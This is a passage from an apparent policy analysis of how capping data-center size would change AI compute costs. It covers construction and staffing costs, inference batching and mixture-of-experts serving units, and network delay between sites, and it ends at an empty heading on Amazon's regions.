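None of these models shows how cost changes with size. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a 200 MW campus at $8.2 billion and a one-gigawatt campus at $41 billion, exactly five times as much. He probably scaled one figure up to get the other, so the match isn't evidence that size makes no difference. Epoch AI's earlier model of a 100 MW site came to $10.8 million per megawatt, compared with $8.5 million in its later one. The earlier model used H100 servers and older prices, so nobody can tell how much of the fall is an economy of scale.

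The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the life-cycle value of a 100 MW site with GB200 racks at roughly $10 billion. This is what the site earns over twelve years, minus its costs, plus a resale value at the end, discounted at about 6% a year. The estimate assumes that a chip-hour initially sells for $10, that the chips are busy 70% of the time, and that the owner replaces them every four years. The $10 figure is close to on-demand prices. Customers with multi-year contracts generally pay less, but even a price well below $10 would exceed a cost of $2.31 per chip-hour.

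Bank of America research estimates that computing equipment makes up about 80% of capital cost, compared with 64% in Epoch AI's model and 68% in Van Nieuwerburgh's. A cap mainly affects the remaining costs, so splitting a campus looks more expensive under Epoch AI's figures than under Bank of America's.

### Why a large rise in a small item adds little

The rise in total cost is the sum of each item's share multiplied by that item's own rise:

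total rise = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

A 10% rise in server prices would add 6% to the total cost, while doubling staff costs would add less than 2%. Servers are the largest item, and they cost the same wherever they are installed.

Electricity is the item most likely to make splitting a campus expensive, because power from small gas plants costs more. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, using these plants adds roughly 15 cents per kWh, which raises the cost of an H100 by at most about 20 cents an hour, or 8% of its rent.

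On Epoch AI's campus, the same 15 cents would raise the price of electricity by 180%. Electricity is 7% of total cost, so total cost would rise by about 12.5%. This is higher than the 8% for the H100 partly because it is measured against the owner's cost rather than the rent.

### What each additional site costs

Epoch AI's model includes substations, fiber, labor and land, but its description doesn't list their dollar costs. The amounts below are mostly round guesses, chosen to be high where there was a choice.

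| For each additional site | 200 MW | 50 MW | 5 MW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation and grid connection | $20 million | $20 million | $3 million | Assumed |
| Spare 2.5 MW generator | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | Price per kW sourced (Newkirk and colleagues), size assumed |
| Other spare equipment | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | Assumed |
| Permits, studies and lawyers | $5 million | $3 million | $1 million | Assumed |
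| Fiber to other sites | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million | Assumed |
| Guards and technicians, per year | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | $1.15 million | Assumed |
| Rise in the cost of the building itself | 2% | 5% | 15% | Assumed |
| Rise in PUE | None | None | 0.2 | Assumed |

The 5 MW sites are cheap to connect because the table assumes that each one can use an existing substation with spare capacity. For each larger site, the table includes a $20 million connection cost, and it does not subtract the cost of the equipment that the single campus would no longer need.

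It takes about five people to fill one post around the clock. At $80,000 a year for a guard and $150,000 for a technician, one post of each costs $1.15 million a year. The estimate includes two posts of each kind at the larger sites. It probably overstates the cost at 50 MW and above, since a site of that size already needs technicians for its servers. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* calls labor costs negligible for a gigawatt, but they can't be negligible for 200 sites that each have their own night shift.

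Fiber costs little because answers to users are mostly text, which needs little bandwidth. If a 200 MW site has 153,000 H100-equivalents, each producing 1,000 four-byte tokens a second, its total output is about 5 gigabits a second. According to Van Berkel, a single Starlink laser link can carry up to 100 gigabits a second. Most of the $5 million would go on digging the trench. The table excludes the cost of the extra capacity that training across sites would need. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* adds that links between sites add points of failure, which can make training runs less reliable.

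The rise in the cost of the building itself is the least certain row. It covers smaller orders, repeated design work and contractors setting up again at each site. Data halls are much the same anywhere, so the rise should be small at 200 MW, but the 15% estimate at 5 MW could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Multiplying a purchase price by Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 gives a yearly cost. The company needs 4, 19 or 199 more sites than it would without the split, which gives the following totals.

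| Added cost per year (calculated) | 5 sites of 200 MW | 20 sites of 50 MW | 200 sites of 5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, spares, permits and fiber | $19 million | $82 million | $259 million |
| Guards and technicians | $9 million | $44 million | $229 million |
| More expensive buildings | $36 million | $90 million | $270 million |
| Less efficient cooling | None | None | $104 million |
| Total | $64 million | $216 million | $862 million |
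| Rise in total cost | 0.8% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cost of a chip-hour, from $1.62 | $1.63 | $1.66 | $1.78 |

Splitting the campus into 5 MW sites raises the cost of buildings and plant by 29%, and running costs other than electricity by about three-quarters. The cost of servers and networking, which is 68% of the total, doesn't change, so the total rises by only 10%.

Epoch AI's one-gigawatt figure covers only computing equipment. If a law also counted cooling, the split would require about a fifth more sites, adding roughly another percentage point to the cost for 5 MW sites and much less for the larger sizes.

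The effect of this added cost depends on the owner's profit margin. At Carnegie's price of $10 an hour, a company that sells 70% of its hours makes a profit of $7.69 on each hour sold, and a 10% rise in cost reduces that profit by 23 cents. If competition pushed the price down to $2.60, the same 23 cents would be most of the 29-cent profit.

The table excludes taxes. Epoch AI estimates tax breaks from the reported tax status of large data centers, and smaller ones may not get the same terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state incentives would reduce the value of a 100 MW site by $338 million. A 50 MW site costs about $1.9 billion, so states would probably still compete for it. A 5 MW site costs about $190 million, so its developer has much less to bargain with.

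### What smaller sites could save

A company that builds the same 50 MW site twenty times should get better at it. If standard designs and factory-made modules cut the cost of buildings and plant by 5%, the total cost would fall by about 1%, which is more than splitting the campus into 200 MW sites would add. But a one-gigawatt campus also repeats the same hall many times, so the company may get much of this saving without a cap.

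Very large sites can also raise labor costs. Quartz reports that peak crews for the operator DataBank used to reach 750 workers, while its Red Oak campus was expected to need 4,000 to 5,000. Workers relocate for such jobs, and employers pay their moving and daily expenses on top of higher wages. Twenty smaller sites need about as much labor in total, but employers can hire more of it locally.

Permitting can favor either a single campus or several smaller sites. Quartz reports that permits for an American data center usually take 6 to 18 months, and some projects wait more than two years. A single campus needs only one set of approvals, which Epoch AI gives as one reason it might be cheaper, but a refusal stops the whole gigawatt. A company that needs 20 smaller sites and expects one application in ten to fail can apply for 22 or 23 and still get roughly 20.

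The largest possible saving from splitting a campus is time. Epoch AI notes that spreading training across locations makes it easier to use spare power capacity, and the same should hold for inference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if the centers could reduce their power demand 1% of the time. An owner with many sites could reduce demand at one site by rerouting work to others, as the EPRI project plans to do.

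Smaller sites may also get their equipment sooner. Industry analysts told the Carnegie researchers that turbines of about 50 MW or more take two to three years or longer to deliver, and that smaller ones arrive faster. Large transformers take more than two years on average to deliver in North America, and up to five. Twenty small sites need more transformers than one campus, but not all of them have to be the largest kind.

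Carnegie's model can be used to compare time with the cost of splitting. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' results, doubling electricity costs lowers the value of a 100 MW site by $441 million. Using Epoch AI's inputs, doubling the price of power would add about $59 million a year to the site's costs. Each extra dollar of yearly cost therefore lowers the site's value by about $7.50.

At that rate, splitting a gigawatt into 50 MW sites costs about $1.6 billion in value. A three-month delay costs $178 million per 100 MW, or $1.8 billion for a gigawatt, so opening the 50 MW sites about three months earlier than the campus would offset the cost of the split. The head start needed would be less than a month for 200 MW sites and a little over a year for 5 MW sites. If the split instead added three months of permit work, the cost at 50 MW would about double.

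These break-even times depend on the price of $10 per chip-hour, since a lower price would make waiting less costly. They already account for a delayed company being able to buy its chips later. A year's delay lowers the value of a 100 MW site by only $543 million, even though the site takes in nearly $200 million a month at first.

### Chip prices, chip life and the source of power

The same calculation gives the following results when one assumption changes at a time.

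| Assumption changed | 5 × 200 MW | 20 × 50 MW | 200 × 5 MW | Basis of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 2.5% | 10% | As above |
| Servers and networking at half price | 1.2% | 3.8% | 15% | Assumed |
| Vera Rubin racks at $9.1 million | 0.6% | 2.0% | 8% | Sourced (Wccftech) |
| Computing equipment lasts 3 years | 0.5% | 1.7% | 7% | Sourced (Epoch AI) |
| Computing equipment lasts 7 years | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12% | Sourced (Epoch AI) |
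| On-site gas at every site | 2.7% | 7.2% | 25% | Prices from Newkirk and colleagues' model |
| Gas on the campus, grid power at small sites | −3.8% | −2.1% | 5% | Same prices, choice of source assumed |
| 5 MW sites lose tax incentives | | | 15% | Loss sourced (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) |
| 5 MW sites pay commercial power rates | | | 15% | Rates sourced (Wing VC) |
| 5 MW sites each need a $20 million substation | | | 15% | Assumed |

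More expensive chips make the penalty a smaller percentage of the total, because the extra substations and guards cost the same whatever is in the racks. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports cost figures for Nvidia's generation after Blackwell from the chairman of Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer. A gigawatt holds 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, which leaves almost $15 billion of the $47 billion for everything else. That is close to Epoch AI's $14 billion, so the rise in cost per gigawatt seems to come almost entirely from the computing equipment.

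A short chip life also makes the cost of splitting a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI estimates the yearly total at about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, and splitting adds the same dollar amount in both cases.

The cost of splitting a campus depends most on the source of power, and whether grids have room for the smaller sites matters more than all the fences and spare generators. If the campus and the smaller sites both run on their own gas plants, the penalty nearly triples at 50 MW and reaches about a quarter of the total at 5 MW. But a gigawatt campus may have to burn gas, at about 14 cents per kWh, because no local grid can supply it, while a 50 MW site can get grid power at the ordinary rate of 8.34 cents. In that case, splitting the campus lowers the cost of a chip-hour by about 2%.

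Even a site with a grid connection might not get the industrial rate. The average American industrial customer paid 9.17 cents per kWh in June 2026 and the average commercial customer paid 14.19 cents, according to government figures cited in Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* A 5 MW site that runs day and night would appeal to a utility and might well get the lower rate, but the owner would have to negotiate that rate with many utilities.

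The grid also has costs that don't appear on the owner's bill. Huang (2026) reports in *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* that, according to suppliers, most cost models count only the electricity a data center uses and leave out power plants, transmission and grid infrastructure. Epoch AI includes substations but assumes the grid supplies all the power. If regulators made data centers pay for new transmission lines, the gigawatt campus would probably owe more per megawatt than small sites that fit into existing capacity.

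### Why the estimate fails at 16 chips

The formula assumes that operators buy the same kinds of things for the smaller sites as for the campus, only less efficiently. A site with 16 H100s is too small for this assumption to hold. Its chips cost $500,000, and using Epoch AI's factors for equipment, buildings and power, the site costs roughly $160,000 a year to own and run. A guard post costs $400,000 a year, and the spare generator costs four times as much as the chips.

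To keep the penalty below 10%, everything a separate site requires would have to cost less than about $16,000 a year, which pays for one technician for five or six weeks. The owner would therefore do without the guards, the generator and the substation, and put two servers in the back room of an ordinary building. The costs would then be rent, electricity at the building's rate, a technician's travel time and the business lost in each power cut. Epoch AI's model has no figures for most of these.

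The company would also have to buy different servers, which are the largest item at 60% of the bill. The calculation assumes that server prices don't rise, but it uses prices for the 72-chip racks that a 16-chip cap would ban. The replacements might serve large models less efficiently.

Whether renting space in a shared data center gets around this depends on how the law counts tenants' chips. Wing VC cites a wholesale price of about $196 per kilowatt a month, or roughly $40,000 a year for two servers, which is not much more than the buildings and plant cost for Epoch AI's campus. If the law adds all the tenants' chips together, a second customer's server would put the building over the limit. If it counts each tenant separately, one company could rent space in thousands of buildings, and different companies could fill a single building with as many chips as it can power.

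## Measurements of how many chips cheap inference needs

Splitting a campus into 5 MW sites raises the cost of a chip-hour by about 10%. A cap would raise an inference provider's costs far more if sites were too small to hold an efficient serving unit, because each chip would then produce fewer tokens per hour. For the large open models with published measurements, an efficient unit has roughly 70 to 320 chips and needs less than half a megawatt.

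### Why chips sit idle while they write

When a chip generates a token for a single user, it performs about two operations with each parameter it reads from memory. At 4-bit precision a parameter takes up half a byte, so the chip performs about four operations per byte. An H100 can perform 591 operations in the time it needs to read one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

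Serving a batch of 100 users takes hardly longer than serving one, because each reading of the parameters serves the whole batch, so the cost per token falls almost a hundredfold. The cost stops falling when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which on an H100 happens at about 148 users (591 ÷ 4), or twice that at 8-bit precision. Beyond that point, a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token, and the provider does better to start a second copy of the model.

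Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, express the waste as a utilization rate:

utilization = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ peak operations per second

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. For example, DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 37 billion active parameters. A server with eight H100s produces 620 tokens a second when running it, which takes about 46 trillion operations a second. The eight chips could perform 7,916 trillion, so utilization is 0.6%. With only one user, utilization falls to about 0.03%.

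### Why mixture-of-experts models need more users and more chips

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token to only eight of them, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but it reduces the savings from batching, because different users' tokens go to different experts and so share fewer parameters. With 148 users, the average expert receives fewer than five tokens. To give each expert an average of 148 tokens, the provider needs 32 times as many users, or about 4,700.

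The first few dozen users share very little. If tokens choose experts at random, a batch of b tokens uses this share of them:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/32)^b

One token uses 3% of the experts, 32 tokens use 64%, and 100 tokens use 96%. Going from one user to 32 therefore makes the chips read about 20 times as many expert parameters to produce 32 times as many tokens. Adding users keeps increasing these reads substantially until the batch uses nearly all the experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also finds that memory traffic at first grows almost in line with the number of users.

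One eight-chip server can't hold enough users at once to make inference cheap. The chips keep a KV cache in memory for each conversation and reread it for every new token. In DeepSeek's design, the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token of conversation, according to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026). Yuan and Long put the server's limit at around 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens, which looks much too high. Each of those conversations would take up about 2.3 gigabytes, and the server has only about 240 gigabytes left after loading the model at 4-bit precision, enough for about 100 conversations. The argument against small servers is therefore stronger than Yuan and Long make it.

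Expert parallelism solves this by spreading the experts over many chips. Each chip then holds only a few experts per layer, which leaves more memory for conversations, and those experts receive tokens from all of the group's users. But tokens have to travel between chips twice in each of these layers, to reach their experts and to return. Some experts also receive many more tokens than others, and the whole group waits for the busiest chip. DeepSeek duplicates 32 experts to even out the load.

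### Where the 80-fold gap comes from

Yuan and Long estimate what R1 costs to serve on different numbers of chips. They spread the $350,000 price of an eight-H100 server over two years and add electricity, for a total of $21 an hour. At a usable speed, the server handles 16 users at 17 tokens a second each, and a million output tokens cost about $21. If the provider overloads it with 100 users at 6 tokens a second each, the cost falls to $9.41. On 96 chips, a million output tokens cost $0.26, about one-eightieth of the cost on a single server at a usable speed.

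The paper argues for a low-cost chip, the HTX-301 from the Taiwanese company Skymizer, and Yuan and Long thank two Skymizer executives for help with its prices and capabilities. The chip has little arithmetic capacity but a lot of cheap memory, and they estimate that it would serve R1 for about $12 per million tokens at any scale. Comparing the chip with an expensive eight-GPU server helps the paper's case.

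The two systems in the 80-fold comparison also serve users at different speeds, about 11 tokens a second each on the large cluster and 17 on the single server. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens a second, cuts each chip's output about thirtyfold, from 5,900 to 200. If H100s followed the same curve, the difference between 11 and 17 would explain about a factor of two. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from software. The single-server figures come from a developer's benchmark of a compressed 4-bit version of the model, while specialists had spent months tuning code for the large cluster.

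The large-cluster figure comes from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which describes a test by the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The team had 96 H100s in 12 servers and ran DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1. It tested prefill (reading prompts) and decoding (writing answers) separately, using 72 of the chips for decoding. In the decoding test, each server produced 22,282 tokens a second with 2,000-token prompts. The team estimated the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, which implies a chip price of about $2 an hour.

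In the same test, the team also ran the model on the same cluster in separate groups of 16 chips, which is a much better comparison for a facility cap. The large group decoded 5.2 times as fast per server as the groups of 16. LMSYS attributes this largely to batches four times as big, since on 16 chips the parameters alone fill more than half of the memory. The table prices all these results at Yuan and Long's rate of $21 per server-hour.

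| Serving unit | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user | Decoding cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, usable speed (Yuan and Long) | 34 | 17 | $21 |
| 8 H100s, overloaded (Yuan and Long) | 78 | 6 | $9.41 |
| 16 H100s (LMSYS) | about 540 | Not given | about $1.36 |
| 72 H100s (LMSYS) | 2,785 | about 11 | $0.26 |
| 144 H800s (DeepSeek's own service) | 1,850 | 20–22 | about $0.39 |

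Doubling the number of chips from 8 to 16 can't plausibly make each one seven times as productive, so most of the drop between the second and third rows must come from software and setup. The factor of 5.2 is a more reasonable estimate of the penalty for small units, though probably still too high, because the groups of 16 lacked several of the large group's optimizations. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens a second per server on Nvidia's H20, which does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100. The groups of 16 H100s produced only about 4,300, with prompts half as long. The H20 does have more memory, but the result suggests that the 16-chip setup wasn't heavily optimized.

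The large group's result also has weaknesses. Users waited two to five seconds for the first token and about a tenth of a second for each later one. The team had no statistics from live traffic, so it placed the experts using data that matched the test. Load balancing raised decoding speed by a factor of 2.54, and a service with less predictable traffic could lose much of that gain. Still, vLLM, a rival serving program, reached a reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200 chip using the same method.

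### DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek described its production system in a March 1, 2025 article, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the account. The system used H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Each prefill unit had 32 chips with nine experts per layer on each chip, and each decoding unit had 144 chips with two experts per layer on each. Every chip also held one expert that all tokens use. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 32 chips as the minimum for prefill, so that every expert gets a large enough batch.

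Each decoding server produced about 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) also gives the per-chip figure. By Yuan and Long's formula, this is a utilization of about 14%, which is lower than the 20 to 25% they credit to DeepSeek but still over 20 times the utilization of their single server.

The 144-chip unit shows no cost advantage over the 72-chip one. The two aren't quite comparable, because DeepSeek served real users, with longer conversations and roughly twice the speed per user. In a test that imitated DeepSeek's conditions more closely, the 72-chip group came within 6.6% of the output in DeepSeek's published performance profile, which used 128 chips. A group of about 72 chips therefore seems to achieve most of the economies of scale for this model, though a larger group may still give users some extra speed.

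Over 24 hours, DeepSeek's service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. It used an average of 226.75 servers, which would cost $87,072 for the day at $2 per chip-hour, or $0.52 per million output tokens, including the cost of reading the prompts. At the reported speeds, about 131 of the servers were writing output (decoding) and 95 were reading prompts (prefill). One decoding unit and its share of prefill chips would therefore total about 250 chips, which is a better guide to the smallest efficient site than the size of the decoding unit alone.

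At its peak, DeepSeek's entire service for these two models, serving its website, app and paying developers, used 278 servers, or 2,224 chips. At 1.31 kW per chip, they would need 2.9 MW, so the whole service would have fitted on one 5 MW site.

### Cost against speed

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the trade between cheap tokens and fast ones. Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, calculates the time that N chips need to produce the next token for everyone in a batch:

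time per token = network delay + the larger of (bytes read ÷ (N × memory speed)) and (operations ÷ (N × arithmetic speed))

Adding chips shortens the second term because they split the reading and the arithmetic. But it lengthens the first term, because more chips have to exchange results in every layer and each exchange takes at least several microseconds. Past some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. Adding users also slows the model, because the chips exchange more data as the batch grows.

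The program searches over batch sizes, numbers of chips and ways of dividing the model. To choose one point on each curve, Erdil assumes that customers value a token in proportion to the fourth power of the speed at which tokens are generated, and that an H100 costs $2 an hour. A small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, which speeds up generation further.

| Model | H100s per unit | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
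|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 61 | $1.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23 | 128 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4, as outsiders have described it | 100 | 61 | $4.53 |

The two Llama models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, and need only seven or eight chips. The other three are mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 costs more here than in the measured deployments because each user gets tokens around ten times as fast as in the SGLang test.

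If cost doesn't matter, the fastest setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses 14 chips and gives a single user 215 tokens a second. Recent measurements also show that small groups of chips can be very fast. In August 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported 340 tokens a second for one user of the GLM-5 model on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips running software called TileRT, compared with a best result of 181 on a 72-chip rack. TileRT serves only one request at a time, so its tokens are very expensive. A cap of 16 chips would harm cheap, high-volume services more than the premium "fast modes" that some companies sell.

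### Slow links between the same chips

A company with many tiny sites might try to join them into one large serving unit. Jiang, Glušac and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving*, show how much slow links could reduce performance. They ran three dense models on a 32-chip machine made by Tenstorrent, first with its own fast links and then with artificial delays that imitate ordinary network connections between servers. The chips and batches stayed the same.

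The slow links cut throughput by an average of 47.3% across 36 configurations, with a range of 23.5% to 67.4%. Exchanging 64 kilobytes among four to eight chips takes 15 to 21 microseconds on the fast links and 119 to 257 microseconds on the slow ones. The smallest model needs about 130 exchanges per token and lost no more than a third of its throughput. The two larger models need 257 to 484 exchanges per token and lost at least half of their throughput. When eight chips ran the smallest model over the slow links, they spent 63% of each step communicating.

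Glušac works for Tenstorrent, which sells its machines partly on their fast links, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. Jiang and colleagues emulated the slow links inside one cluster, so real links between distant sites could be worse. Light takes about 5 microseconds to cross a kilometre of fibre, so 20 to 50 kilometres of cable would by itself add 100 to 250 microseconds to every exchange.

Dense models divide their work differently from expert-parallel ones, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But the volume of data exchanged between chips makes it impractical to split an expert-parallel unit between sites. DeepSeek-V3 represents a token inside the model as 7,168 numbers, and sends them to eight experts and back in each of 58 layers. In DeepSeek's number formats, this is up to 10 megabytes of traffic per token written. A 72-chip unit split over five sites of at most 16 chips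 would need connections carrying more than 10 terabits a second. The finished text from a whole 200 MW site needs only about 5 gigabits a second.

Under a cap of 5 MW or more, a company can keep each unit on one site, connected by fast links, and send only text in and out. The losses from slow links would therefore arise only if the cap were too small for one unit or if a rule limited the links themselves. Scher and Thiergart's example of a link limit, 128 chips per group, would allow the 72-chip unit but not DeepSeek's 144-chip unit.

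### Newer racks, larger models and longer conversations

These measurements mostly use H100s and a model from 2024. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports results for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, where 72 chips share very fast links. Each chip decodes 13,386 tokens a second, 4.8 times the H100 result. With number formats closer to those used in the H100 test, each chip decodes 9,087 tokens a second, or about 3.3 times the H100 result. Only part of the gain comes from the rack's links, because each chip is itself much faster than an H100.

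Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1. The newer GB300 rack was the cheapest system at every speed they analysed. At 50 tokens a second for each user, it cost $0.156 per million output tokens. They attribute this to the rack's 72 linked chips. Servers with eight chips have to send much of the traffic between experts over a slower network.

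But a larger model doesn't necessarily need more chips. Shan and colleagues report that the GB300 results improved when engineers spread the experts over 16 chips instead of 8, with several groups of prefill chips feeding each decoding group. On the related B300 server, part of the gain came from using four chips instead of eight. Newer chips have much more memory and store parameters in fewer bits, so a copy of the model fits on fewer of them. By contrast, LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running a trillion-parameter model on 128 H200s, an older chip.

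Newer chips don't make a 16-chip cap much less restrictive, because the cap is measured in H100-equivalents. By the specifications that Yuan and Long list, a B200 has about 2.3 times the arithmetic speed of an H100. Even a standard eight-chip B200 server would therefore exceed the cap, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

Longer conversations take up more memory, so a provider needs more chips to hold the same number of users. In a record of coding agents that Jiang and colleagues analysed, the typical step kept 118,656 tokens of context from earlier steps and wrote 214 new ones. At the busiest moment, 36 open sessions held 9.6 million tokens. At DeepSeek's 70 kilobytes per token, those sessions would fill about 670 gigabytes, as much as R1's parameters at 8-bit precision, and sixteen H100s could not hold both.

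SemiAnalysis has built a benchmark from similar sessions, with a median prompt of 140,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* notes that with prompts this long, the results depend on the speed of the chips, the memory for stored conversations, and how fast those conversations move between servers.

But long conversations also reduce the advantage of large batches. The chips can read the parameters once for the whole batch, but they have to read each user's stored conversation separately. Erdil calculates that for conversations of 100,000 tokens, this separate reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens on Mistral Large 2, a dense model, regardless of batch size. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token, which suggests a minimum of about $1. Adding about $1 to both the 16-chip and the 72-chip cost would shrink the gap between them from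 fivefold to less than twofold. The true gap would be somewhat larger, because the 16-chip group has less memory for conversations and would have to run smaller batches.

### How many serving units fit under each cap

At 1.31 kW per H100, 96 chips need about 0.13 MW, and a complete DeepSeek-style set of 250 chips needs 0.33 MW. The largest deployment that Yuan and Long include has 320 chips, which need about 0.42 MW.

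| Cap | Groups of 96 chips | Complete sets of 250 chips | Groups of 320 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips (0.02 MW) | None | None | None |
| 5 MW | 39 | 15 | 11 |
| 50 MW | about 400 | about 150 | about 120 |
| 200 MW | about 1,600 | about 610 | about 480 |
| 1 GW | about 7,900 | about 3,100 | about 2,400 |

For serving models, the minimum efficient scale, the size beyond which unit cost hardly falls, is therefore well below 5 MW. The largest unit in the table could grow tenfold and still fit on a 5 MW site. Newer racks don't change this conclusion much. Shan and colleagues put the total power for a B200 at 2.17 kW, so a 72-chip rack with similar chips would need about 0.16 MW, and a 5 MW site could hold around 30 such racks.

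There are two reasons for caution about 5 MW. First, the leading American companies don't publish the size of their models or serving units, so the evidence comes almost entirely from open models. Second, inference is cheap only when a unit is fully used. The 72-chip test had more than 18,000 conversations running at once, and a provider that offers dozens of less popular models couldn't keep a unit of each busy at every 5 MW site. It would have to run some models at only a few sites and send requests for those models there.

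A cap of 16 chips rules out the efficient design for large mixture-of-experts models. In the SGLang test, the large groups were up to 3.3 times as fast as groups of 16 at prefill and 5.2 times as fast at decoding. With DeepSeek's mix of servers, slowdowns of that size would raise its daily cost from $87,000 to about $380,000, not counting the extra cost of running thousands of tiny sites. DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,000 that day had it charged R1's full price for every token. Its real revenue was much lower, because it gave much of the service away and charged less for V3, so at the higher cost it might well have lost money.

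Companies would adapt to such a cap by choosing different models and chips. They could go back to dense models, which run efficiently on eight chips but need more arithmetic for each token. They could also buy chips with slower arithmetic and more memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* finds that memory speed, not arithmetic speed, limits decoding on 16 H20s, and that the H20 can do about an eighth as much arithmetic as the H100 for each byte it can read. If the law counts H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, a site limited to 16 H100-equivalents could hold more than 100 H20s, enough for a large expert-parallel group.

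## Measurements of delay and load sharing between sites

A cap of 5 MW or more would hardly change how many tokens each chip produces, but it would spread the chips across many smaller sites. Requests might travel farther or wait longer for a free chip, and the company might have to keep spare chips at every site. These losses are small if the sites can share work, because sending a request to another continent adds about a fifth of a second and a typical reply takes several seconds or more.

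### Where the time in a reply goes

The time to first token, which is how long a user waits for the answer to begin, has three parts. Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026), in *GORGO*, write it as

time to first token = network travel + queueing + reading the new part of the prompt

The user then waits for the model to write the answer, which takes the number of tokens divided by the writing speed.

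*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by engineers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, timed a trillion-parameter model on eight H200 chips and set a target output speed of 40 tokens a second. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) put the network delay between a cloud company's regions (its clusters of data centers in different parts of the world) at up to 200 milliseconds (ms).

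| Part of the wait | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Network travel | A few ms nearby, up to 200 ms between continents |
| Queueing | Almost nothing if chips are free, several seconds if they are not |
| Reading the prompt | 0.44 s for 1,000 tokens, 1.84 s for 32,000, 7.4 s for 128,000 |
| Writing the answer | 12.5 s for 500 tokens at 40 tokens a second |

With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 500, processing the prompt takes 0.72 seconds and the whole reply takes about 13 seconds. Sending the request to another continent increases the total time by 1.5% and the wait for the first token by more than 25%.

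Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Writing the answer took up most of the total time. The wait grew in proportion to the length of the answer and barely depended on the length of the prompt. Coding agents send long prompts and get short answers, so for a model popular with them, the time to first token was a larger share of the total. Over the year, prompts became longer and answers shorter, which makes the time spent reading prompts more important.

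### Uses that need a fast reply

Voice assistants need to start answering quickly, because a pause of even half a second feels long in conversation. Code completion needs the whole reply quickly, because a suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed past it, and it may be only a few tokens long. In both cases 200 ms of network travel time is a large part of the wait, so a provider would want to serve these users from their own continent. A robot that corrects its movements many times a second can't wait for replies from a distant site.

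Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, model where the world should build its data centers. They assume that 5% of computing has to stay local, such as robot control, real-time machine vision and safety-critical autonomous systems. They also assume that 25% of the work on AI servers can run anywhere or wait until later, and that the rest needs a response from the network within 100 ms. Nobody seems to have measured these shares for AI services. The 100 ms limit is loose. The model counts 0.01 ms of round-trip delay for each kilometre of fibre and adds 20% for detours and 5 ms for processing, so a site can be about 7,900 km away, which is farther than New York is from London (about 5,600 km).

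Long agent tasks can use distant sites even though they involve many requests. If a site's distance adds 100 ms to each request, 200 requests in a row take 20 seconds longer, which hardly matters in a task that takes an hour. Batch work, such as labelling a million documents overnight, can wait for hours. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, charges half price for batch work.

### Delays between Amazon's regions

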